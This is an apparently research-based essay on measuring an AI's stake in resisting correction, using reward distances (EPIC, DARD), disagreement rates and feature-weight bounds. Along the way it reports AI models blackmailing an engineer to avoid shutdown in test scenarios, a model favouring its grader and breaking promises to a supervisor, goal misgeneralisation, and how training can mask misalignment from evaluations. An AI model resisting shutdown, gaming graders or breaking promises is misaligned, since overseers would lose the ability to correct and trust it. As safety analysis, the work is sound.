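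Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 update. Why such narrow training has such broad effects remains an open question. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

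*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also offers some support for staying close to the original weights. Stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task, and lowering the learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Both measures tend to keep the weights closer to where they started, so moving the weights less may be a sensible precaution. But a guarantee would require a distance below which broad misbehaviour cannot occur, and these experiments don't show one. They also measure how often a model gives bad answers, not how much it would lose, by its own values, if someone corrected it.

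### When close coefficients guarantee a small stake

The guarantee does exist when both sets of values are weighted sums of the same features. Let φ be a list of measurable features of each step, such as time saved and money spent, and let w be the list of weights that a reward function gives them:

R(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′)

The intended values give the features weights w_H, and the learned values use w_A. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) defines the *successor features* ψ(π) of a policy π as the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. The return is then J(π) = w · ψ(π), where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature's total and adding up the results. This separates what an agent values, w, from what its policy brings about, ψ(π).

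The previous section showed that the AI's stake and the human loss add up to the amount by which the AI overrates its own best policy plus the amount by which it underrates the humans' best policy. With weighted sums, this becomes:

stake + human loss = (w_A − w_H) · (ψ(π_A) − ψ(π_H))

The product of two lists in this sense is never larger than the product of their lengths. If the length of φ never exceeds φ_max, then the length of ψ never exceeds φ_max/(1 − γ), because the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Two such lists can differ by at most twice that amount. Since the human loss can't be negative, it follows that:

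stake ≤ 2 φ_max ‖w_A − w_H‖ / (1 − γ)

Barreto and colleagues proved a bound of this form to show that an agent will do well on a new task if it has already solved a similar one. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), replaces the distance between weights with the largest gap between the two rewards at any step, so the bound no longer requires shared features.

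In the commuting example, we can give each of the four combinations of weather and transport a feature that is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, so φ_max is 1 and the coefficients are the numbers in the table. Version 1 of the app overrates cycling in the rain by 5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 5/0.1 = 100. The stake is 5, the human loss is 20, and the app's range is 25, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. If the app had overrated cycling in the rain by 0.05 instead, the bound would be 1, or about 2.5% of its range.

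How far ahead an AI plans also affects the bound. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. In the commuting example, the range grows just as fast, so the bound stays the same as a share of the range. But a one-off loss from resisting correction does not grow. A small daily loss from an error can therefore give the app a reason to resist that it would not have if it planned less far ahead.

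Barreto and colleagues point out that the link between close weights and similar performance also depends on the choice of features, and they leave open how to choose them well. If a feature can grow without limit, as the number of paperclips might, φ_max is infinite and the bound is uninformative. And if the learned values leave out something that people care about, the missing weight is itself an error, which may be large.

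### Scale and sign

Even where the bound holds, the raw distance between coefficients can be misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. For any reward function R and positive number c, R and cR rank all policies identically, but a large enough c puts them arbitrarily far apart. Conversely, for a tiny positive ε, εR and −εR are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders (unless R is constant).

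If the commuting app learns its owner's table with every number multiplied by 1,000, its coefficients are about 13,000 away from the owner's. But its best policy is the same, so it would lose nothing by being corrected. If the owner's table is instead divided by 1,000, so that cycling on a dry day is worth 0.010, and the app learns that table with every sign reversed, the distance is less than 0.03. But the app's best policy is now to cycle only in the rain, which is the worst policy by the owner's values. Correcting the app would lower its return, measured by its learned values, from −0.04 to −0.08, the entire range between its best and worst policies.

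The bound still holds here, since it allows a stake of up to 0.53. The stake of 0.04 looks small only because the numbers in the table are scaled down. If what the app loses by resisting is scaled down equally, it has as much reason to resist as it would with the full-sized numbers. The scale matters only if the app also has a motive that doesn't shrink with the table, such as a fixed aversion to disobeying its owner.

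Dividing each list of coefficients by its norm before comparing them fixes the problem in both examples. The distance between R and cR becomes 0, and the distance between εR and −εR becomes 2, the largest possible. Other changes that leave preferences the same, such as adding the same number to every entry, still affect the distance. EPIC was designed to remove the effects of some of these changes.

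### A limit on how fast returns change

Coefficients of bounded features give a guarantee because returns can change only so fast as the coefficients change: by at most φ_max/(1 − γ) for each unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a limit a *Lipschitz constant*. A similar limit would rescue parameter distance for neural networks. Let π_θ be the policy of a network with weights θ, and suppose that for some number L:

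|J_A(π_θ) − J_A(π_θ′)| ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖

Retraining that moved the weights by a distance d would then cost the AI at most L × d by its original values.

No single L can work for all networks, because rescaling a hidden unit can make a network's output arbitrarily sensitive to one of its weights. A value of L might still hold for one network and the weights near it. To be useful, it would have to be small and cover every situation the AI could bring about, including those that never came up in testing. Nobody has established such a value for a large language model. *Position* (2026), a paper about generating network weights with AI, lists "the absence of smooth locality" among the basic difficulties of working with weights. Developers can measure exactly how far retraining has moved a model's weights, but without a value for L they can't convert that distance into a limit on the model's stake.

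## Disagreement in behaviour

Developers can compare what the AI does with what they would want it to do, instead of comparing weights. The *disagreement rate* between two policies, written ε, is the share of situations in which they choose different actions. This rate gives a proven limit on the stake in correction, even if nobody knows what the AI values. But the limit is useful only if the rate is very low and is measured over the right situations.

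The situations a system encounters depend partly on its policy. A driver who misses a turning ends up on roads that a driver who took it never sees, so two drivers could agree about every road on one route and about few roads elsewhere. Anyone reporting a disagreement rate therefore has to say whose route it covers. In imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert, researchers usually use the expert's route. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the rate as the probability that the copy would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs.

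### From disagreements to losses

Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count in full. The highest possible return is then T. Imagine a future in which the AI's policy, π_A, makes every choice. Now let the humans' policy, π_H, make the first choice instead, then the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each replacement changes the return by the AI's values, and the losses add up to the stake:

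stake in correction = Σₜ E[ V_A(sₜ) − Q_A(sₜ, π_H(sₜ)) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t if π_H has made every choice so far. V_A(sₜ) is the return the AI would collect from there by following π_A. Q_A(sₜ, π_H(sₜ)) is the return it would collect if π_H chose one more action and π_A then took over. This result is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved for discounted returns in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states it for runs of fixed length and for all reward functions.

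A step on which the two policies agree adds nothing to the sum. In the commuting example they disagree only on wet days, when π_H takes the bus. On each of those days the app loses 1 by the learned values of version 1, and 94 by those of version 2. The disagreement rate is 50% in both versions because every disagreement counts equally.

To get a limit from the rate alone, we have to assume the worst about every disagreement. A run contains εT disagreements on average. Each costs at most T, because at most T steps remain and none is worth more than 1. Therefore:

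stake in correction ≤ εT²

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's regret can grow with the square of the task's length. The paper counts disagreements on the expert's runs, but the same limit on regret holds when they are counted on the imitator's runs, since the two policies produce the same run until they first disagree.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound has to hold for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, because an imitator may never observe the rewards of the task it is copying. It therefore holds for both R_H and R_A, whatever the AI has come to value, so εT² also limits the human loss. The table shows how low the rate must be for the bound to be useful.

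| Steps in a run (T) | Disagreement rate (ε) | Average disagreements per run | Bound (εT²) | Share of the highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |

In the second row, the bound for two policies that agree 99.9% of the time equals the highest possible return. The bound is uninformative because no stake could exceed that return anyway.

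Losses this large can occur, so a better proof could not rule them out. Suppose an AI has 1,000 steps to build a town. On the first step it chooses the east valley or the west valley, and it spends the other 999 steps building the same way in either valley. R_A gives 1 for each step in the east, R_H gives 1 for each step in the west, and both give 0 otherwise. The two policies disagree on only one of the 1,000 steps, yet the AI would lose its entire return if it were corrected, and humans would lose theirs if it were not. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell showed that three states are enough for the loss to grow this fast.

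### When disagreements can be undone

The town is a hard case because nobody can move it later. Let u be the most that the AI could lose, by its own values, if π_H chose a single action and π_A then took over again. The bound becomes:

stake in correction ≤ uεT

Ross and colleagues proved a bound of this form and noted that u stays small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Taking the bus on one wet day doesn't affect the next, so u is at most one day's reward. If ε is 0.001, T is 1,000 and u is 1, the stake is at most 1 out of 1,000. In the valleys u is 1,000, so the bound is no better than before.

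This tighter bound depends on whose runs supply the situations. To bound the human loss, developers need to count disagreements in situations that π_A reaches, which they can collect by letting the AI act and asking people what they would have done at each step. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, uses the same procedure to teach an imitator to correct its own mistakes. To bound the AI's stake, developers need to count disagreements in situations that would arise after a successful correction. If the AI is meant to act far into the future, they can only guess what those situations are.

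Counting runs instead of steps also avoids the square. If the policies disagree anywhere in a share q of runs, the stake is at most qT. Disagreement in one run in 1,000 therefore puts at most 0.1% of the highest possible return at risk, whereas disagreement on one step in 1,000 could affect every run. Foster and colleagues analysed imitation at the level of whole runs and showed that, for an expert that never chooses at random, a standard way of copying recorded choices can keep the growth of the loss linear in T, provided the copy uses the same rule at every step.

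A high disagreement rate does not necessarily mean that much is at stake. Two taxi drivers might take different streets on every trip and always arrive at the same time. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) train a learner to match an expert's return without reproducing choices that don't affect it. In their experiments, it outperformed methods that copy the expert's actions, especially when its network was much smaller than the expert's.

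### The same behaviour for different reasons

These bounds concern the situations that will arise in use, but developers measure disagreement in tests. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the disagreement rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. If the tests leave out a situation that later arises, no finite k exists, and the test results give no guarantee about the rate in use.

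A factor of this kind appears in Kakade and Langford's analysis of learning agents, which also gives an example of how poorly ordinary experience can cover the situations that matter. An agent moves at random along a row of positions, and two of its three actions take it away from the goal. When the parameter for the row's length is 50, the agent needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. A sample of the situations it usually meets would almost certainly not include the goal.

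Experiments on *goal misgeneralisation* in 2022 showed how a trained system can behave as intended in some situations and pursue the wrong goal in others. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, though it could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It kept following when a new partner visited them in the wrong order, even though it was losing reward.

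On the coin agent's training levels, "fetch the coin" and "run to the right" have a disagreement rate of zero, and more levels of the same kind would not change this. If the agent values reaching the right-hand end, it would lose nothing on those levels by being corrected. But suppose the coin is halfway along a level that ends when the agent takes it. A corrected agent would never reach the right-hand end, so the uncorrected agent would lose everything it values about that level by being corrected. The agent's values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the coin's position.

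The same problem affects learned reward functions. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, notes that researchers usually judge such a function by the performance of the agent trained alongside it. In the paper's experiments, learned reward functions sometimes failed when used to train new agents from scratch, so the first agent's good behaviour had not shown that its reward function was right.

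### Separating two objectives

A language model trained with reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to give whatever answers it predicts will get a high score from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates them. The two objectives usually lead to the same answer, so ordinary tests don't distinguish them. More varied training tasks may not help either, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets as much reward as one with the intended objective.

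*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the objectives by changing what models believe. One copy of a model learned from invented articles, memos and textbooks that the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the model tries to satisfy the grader, each copy should write in the style it believes the grader prefers, so their styles should differ. The larger this difference, the more the model favours the grader's preference over the leadership's.

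The grader and the leadership must conflict, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it after inferring that users like it too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since a capable model may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that.

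Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed less. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

They then tested conflicts involving honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

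| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version also broke its promise in close to 87% of runs. But a developer who tested only the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty would have seen it keep nearly all its promises, and might have concluded that it valued honesty, when its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

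The method also worked reasonably well on models whose aims the researchers already knew. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model the researchers trained to please users was an exception, as it still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

This is better evidence about what a model is pursuing than an ordinary disagreement rate, but it still counts choices without measuring how strongly the model prefers them. A model that breaks 87% of its promises might care only slightly more about the grader than about its developers, in which case it would lose little by being corrected. The method also distinguishes only between objectives that researchers think to set against each other. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close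 to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that they carry different risks.

### A rare choice with lasting effects

Ordinary use seldom gives an AI a real opportunity to resist correction. Suppose an AI makes a million choices, and only one of them decides whether developers can retrain it. If it would resist retraining but agrees with π_H about everything else, its disagreement rate is one in a million, which would barely affect an average over ordinary cases. But if that choice comes early, it determines which values guide almost everything the AI does afterwards. The bound reflects this, since it equals the highest possible return when ε is one in a million and T is one million.

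The AI's policy also cannot easily recover from accepting a correction. The bound uεT assumes that π_A resumes after each disagreement, but the AI no longer follows π_A once a correction has succeeded.

In fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the coverage of safety training, which consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to.

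Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts resembling the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and declines an unethical way of achieving it. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

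Training on cases like the tests greatly improved results on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

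A different kind of data generalised better: transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on about 1/28 as much of this data matched the best result on the original tests, and the resulting model also did best overall on the audits. The two datasets produced models with nearly the same disagreement rate on the tests but different behaviour elsewhere, so the test rate could not have been used to distinguish them.

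### Broader and harder tests

Testers can sample rare situations more often than they occur in ordinary use. If one request in a million gives an AI a chance to resist correction, it takes about a billion requests to produce 1,000 such chances, but testers can write 1,000 scenarios themselves. If the AI accepts correction in all of them, testers can be about 95% confident that it would resist in fewer than 0.3% of scenarios drawn in the same way. They can also search for situations in which the AI's choices differ from the intended ones, as the automated audits do. Variety also helps in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding unused tools and more varied instructions to simple chat exercises made behaviour on the agent tests improve faster.

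This is a good reply to the complaint that averages ignore rare choices. It also makes goal misgeneralisation easier to find, since moving the coin once is enough to show that an agent is not pursuing it. One clear disagreement proves that two policies differ, but finding none may only reflect where the testers looked. The 0.3% figure applies to real opportunities to resist only if the scenarios resemble them, and developers can't safely check this by giving an AI real power over its own correction. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful autonomous behaviour in situations their tests miss. In August 2026, Anthropic likewise described evaluations such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

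An AI may also accept correction in a test because its chance of resisting successfully, multiplied by its stake, is too small to justify trying. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of success and would give up 1 unit by trying, it will accept correction whether its stake is 5 units or 95, so tests in which its chance is always this low cannot distinguish the two. At a 50% chance, it will resist in both cases. Varying the apparent chance of success could narrow down the stake, provided that the AI believes the scenario and the testers know what it would give up by resisting.

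## EPIC: comparing reward functions after removing differences that do not matter

Behavioural tests can miss a wrong preference that an AI has had no occasion to act on. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, while a robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is open, the robot goes there and its behaviour looks correct. If A closes, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for comparing reward functions directly, without first training an agent on them. The paper's measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes differences that can't affect which policies are best, then measures what remains.

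### Differences that never matter

Positive scaling, such as doubling every number in the commuter's table, leaves the best policies alone in every environment. Potential shaping is also harmless. It adds a term that depends only on where a step starts and where it ends:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any bounded function that gives each state a number. Engineers use shaping to make learning easier, for example by rewarding a robot for each step towards its goal instead of only for arriving.

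Shaping works like a loan. In the commuting example, where γ is 0.9, suppose wet days have a potential of 10 and dry days a potential of 0. The app then earns an extra 9 on any day before a wet one, and pays 10 on the wet day itself. From the day before, a payment of 10 tomorrow counts as 9, so the two amounts cancel. The same thing happens over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

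Every potential except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The last one shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the policy doesn't affect that state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where every state has potential c/(γ − 1).

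Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that for any added term other than potential shaping, there is some reward function and some environment for which none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other, and they designed EPIC to give such pairs a distance of zero.

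### The canonical form

Two reward functions may contain different shaping, so EPIC first rewrites each of them in a standard, or *canonical*, form. Let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in state s and ending up in a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical form is:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γm̄

- **−m(s)** removes the potential of the starting state. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), which lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) restores what shaping took away.
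- **γm(s′)** removes the potential of the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for arriving in s′, but it also lowers γm(s′) by γΦ(s′).
- **−γm̄** removes the constant that is left over.

With the commuter's own numbers, m is 8 for dry days and 4 for wet ones, and m̄ is 6. Cycling on a dry day before a wet one has a raw reward of 10, so its canonical reward is 10 − 8 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.2. With the loan described above, the raw reward rises to 19, m becomes 12.5 for dry days and −1.5 for wet ones, and m̄ becomes 5.5. The canonical reward is still 19 − 12.5 − 1.35 − 4.95 = 0.2.

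Computing EPIC does not require knowing how the environment works. Its averages include steps that are impossible where the AI was trained, such as a jump from any state to any other. Gleave and colleagues included these steps because they may become possible where the AI is used.

### From correlation to distance

EPIC then checks how closely the two canonical functions rise and fall together. It does this over a *coverage distribution*, which specifies how much weight each step gets in the comparison. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two functions, the distance is:

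D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for functions with no correlation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying either function by a positive number does not change the distance.

At the railway junction, where an AI has learned the right values for three outcomes but rates a crash at 1.0 instead of 0, there is only one choice and no later state. Canonicalising therefore just subtracts each function's average. If all four outcomes get equal weight, the averages are 0.5 for the intended values and 0.75 for the learned ones. The outcomes differ from these averages by 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5 under the intended values, and by 0.15, −0.05, −0.35 and 0.25 under the learned values. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives −0.04, and the squares add up to 0.46 and 0.21:

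ρ = −0.04 / √(0.46 × 0.21) ≈ −0.13

D = √(1.13/2) ≈ 0.75

By this measure, the AI's values are slightly further from the intended ones than unrelated values would be. But the AI would lose only a sixth of its range if it were corrected. The table compares this case with the variants of the junction and the commuting app, again giving every step equal weight.

| Case | EPIC distance | AI's stake (share of its range) | Human loss (share of their range) |
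|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, AI rates the crash at 1.0 | 0.75 | 17% | 100% |
| Junction, AI rates the crash at 0.91 | 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Junction, AI wrongly expects a crash | 0.75 | 100% | 17% |
| Commuting app, version 1 | 0.43 | 20% | 50% |
| Commuting app, version 2 | 0.94 | 96% | 50% |

A distance is the same in both directions, so the AI that wants a crash and the AI that wrongly expects one get the same score, even though their stakes are very different. Version 1 of the app is much closer to its owner's values than the crash-seeking AI is to its designers' values, but slightly more is at stake with version 1.

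The distance for version 2 is large partly because this app values wet days far more than dry ones. The app can't change the weather, so this preference doesn't affect its choices. EPIC counts the preference anyway because it might matter in another environment.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the same feature with two reward functions for a robot crossing a three-by-three grid. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, its best route is the same under both functions. On a slippery floor, one of the functions makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the functions is 0.27, although comparing the robot's best routes on a dry floor would show no difference.

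### A bound on both losses

A large EPIC distance can go with a small stake, but a sufficiently small distance does guarantee one. For environments with a finite number of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that:

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂(1 − γ)⁻¹ × D

The left-hand side is the AI's stake in correction. Swapping the two reward functions gives the corresponding bound on the human loss, with ‖R_H‖₂ in place of ‖R_A‖₂. As the distance approaches zero, so do both losses.

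The term ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the AI's rewards (the square root of their average square over the coverage distribution), and it expresses the bound in the units of those rewards. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ is larger when the AI plans further ahead, as in the bound for weighted sums of features.

K measures how well the comparison covers the steps that the policies π_A and π_H take. At any time in a run, no step may be more than K times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. A step is a combination of state, action and next state, so an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|²|A| possible steps. A uniform coverage distribution gives each one a probability of 1/(|S|²|A|), but a policy may be certain to take one particular step. K can therefore be as large as |S|²|A|, which is 40,000 with only 100 states and four actions.

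The junction has one state and four actions, so K is 4. The bound is about 38, while the AI's whole range is 0.6. The distance would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee a stake of less than a tenth of the range.

Giving less weight to the outcome that the AI has misjudged makes the distance smaller but the guarantee weaker. Suppose the crash makes up 1% of the comparison and the other three outcomes share the rest equally. The distance falls from 0.75 to 0.24, even though the AI's values and its stake are the same as before. But K rises from 4 to 100, because the AI would cause the crash every time, and the bound rises from 38 to about 260.

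The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the steps π_A and π_H would take. Finding those policies is often impractical, and the environment in which the AI will work may be unknown. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that broadly covers all plausible steps and leaves out very unlikely or impossible ones, which lowers K.

Continuous environments need a further assumption, because a policy may follow an exact path to which the coverage distribution gives no weight. The rewards along that path could then take any value without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards change only gradually between similar steps. Skalse and colleagues object that the bound does not limit the loss as a share of the available return, and they designed STARC partly to provide such a limit.

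EPIC gives no lower limit on either loss, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance between reward functions could give one in every environment. Suppose an agent moves to a random state whatever it does, and its reward depends only on the states it visits. All policies then have the same return, so the AI loses nothing by being corrected, however different its values are. Showing that an AI would lose a lot by being corrected therefore requires knowing something about what its actions can achieve.

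### How well EPIC predicts returns

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances they also devised. *Episode Return Correlation* (ERC) applies the same Pearson formula to the returns of whole runs. *Nearest Point in Equivalence Class* (NPEC) searches the scaled and shaped versions of one reward function for the version closest to the other function.

The first test used an agent that accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre. One reward function rewards the agent only near the centre, and an equivalent one adds shaping for getting closer. EPIC measured a distance of less than 0.001 between them, while ERC measured 0.56 and NPEC 0.58. ERC failed because the runs began in different places, so shaping changed their returns by different amounts. NPEC failed because its search did not find the best match. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds,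 while NPEC took over eight hours. Training agents on the reward functions would have taken over four hours.

In a second test, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward functions to imitate the true one. They learned one by regression on the true rewards, one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour, and two from expert demonstrations with a method called AIRL. They also wrote a fifth function, Mirage, by hand. It matches the true function everywhere except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal.

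They then trained new agents on each function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows each function's EPIC distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, followed by the agents' returns according to the true function. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random exploration | Distance, expert's runs | Distance, mixture of both | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
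|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned functions, those with small distances from the true reward also had good returns, even in the maze that was not used to measure distance. The four functions ranked in the same order by EPIC distance under all three coverage distributions, and no function's distance varied by as much as a factor of two. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, were less stable. Under random exploration, the NPEC distance was 96 times as large for one AIRL function as for the preference-based function, but on the expert's runs it was only twice as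 large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

The agents that AIRL trained alongside its reward functions did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the functions by those agents would have been misleading, as in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues. EPIC identified the problem without training a new agent.

The Mirage row matters most for the argument from small error. Under random exploration, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned function did, and on the expert's runs it was almost indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL function. Random exploration and the expert rarely reached the misleading spot, but an agent that optimises for Mirage seeks it out. The mixture revealed the error because it combined the expert's ability to get round the wall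 with random wandering on the other side.

A coverage distribution based on ordinary use would give almost no weight to a rare chance to resist correction, which is the same problem that disagreement rates have. K would be enormous, but developers wouldn't know that unless they knew which states the AI would reach if it followed its own values.

More recent results also suggest caution about using moderate distances to predict performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied language models that write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them over several rounds. On ten robot-arm tasks, the best functions were at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmarks' own, while random functions averaged 0.65. On four other tasks, the best functions were at 0.3 to 0.45 and random functions averaged 0.74. But within each task, closer functions did not reliably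 produce better agents. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others.

This doesn't contradict the bound, because distances this large make the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also applies to optimal policies, whereas a reward function that is easy to learn from can produce a better agent when training is limited. The reward functions in this study had also been selected for good results, so they probably differed less in quality than those in the maze.

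In all of these experiments, researchers could compute the values of both reward functions. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that include the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that without it, researchers could at least compare reward functions learned by different methods and look for clusters, since several methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one. Researchers studying a trained AI would not know R_A either.

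### Impossible steps

Computing EPIC's canonical form requires rewards for steps that can't happen. Such steps never appear in a learned reward function's training data, so the rewards it assigns them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

An alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict where each action leads. m(s) now averages over states that could follow s, instead of random states, and m(s′) averages over states that could follow s′. The last term averages over steps from the first group of states to the second. Some of these steps may still be impossible, but they are much closer to real ones than jumps between random states are. Shaping still cancels, and the Pearson formula stays the same.

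Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They built a reward function that is equivalent to the true one for possible steps and returns random noise for impossible ones. Its distance from the true function was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. For a function learned by regression, the distances were 0.03 under DARD and 0.69 under EPIC. Yet agents trained on the learned function did better than those trained on the true one. They had fitted the learned function to a shaped version of the true function, which may have been easier to learn from.

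In a robot-arm simulation, EPIC also ranked two learned reward functions in the wrong order. It put the one learned from preferences at a distance of 0.165 from the true reward function, and the one learned by regression slightly farther away, at 0.182. But agents trained on the preference-based function earned 33 on average, while those trained on the regression function earned 82. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based function and 0.050 for the regression function. Results were similar when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the exact model of the environment with a learned one.

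DARD assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment as it did during the comparison, so it is less suitable for predicting what an AI would do with new abilities, which make new steps possible. It also works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in a learned reward function can then outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used.

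### Missing steps

A sample may also leave out most of the steps that the averages require. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination if an agent can jump anywhere, but fewer than 400 if it can only move to a neighbouring square. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that missing steps distort EPIC's averages, because the usual estimate divides by the number of steps that a complete sample would contain. EPIC then fails to remove some of the shaping.

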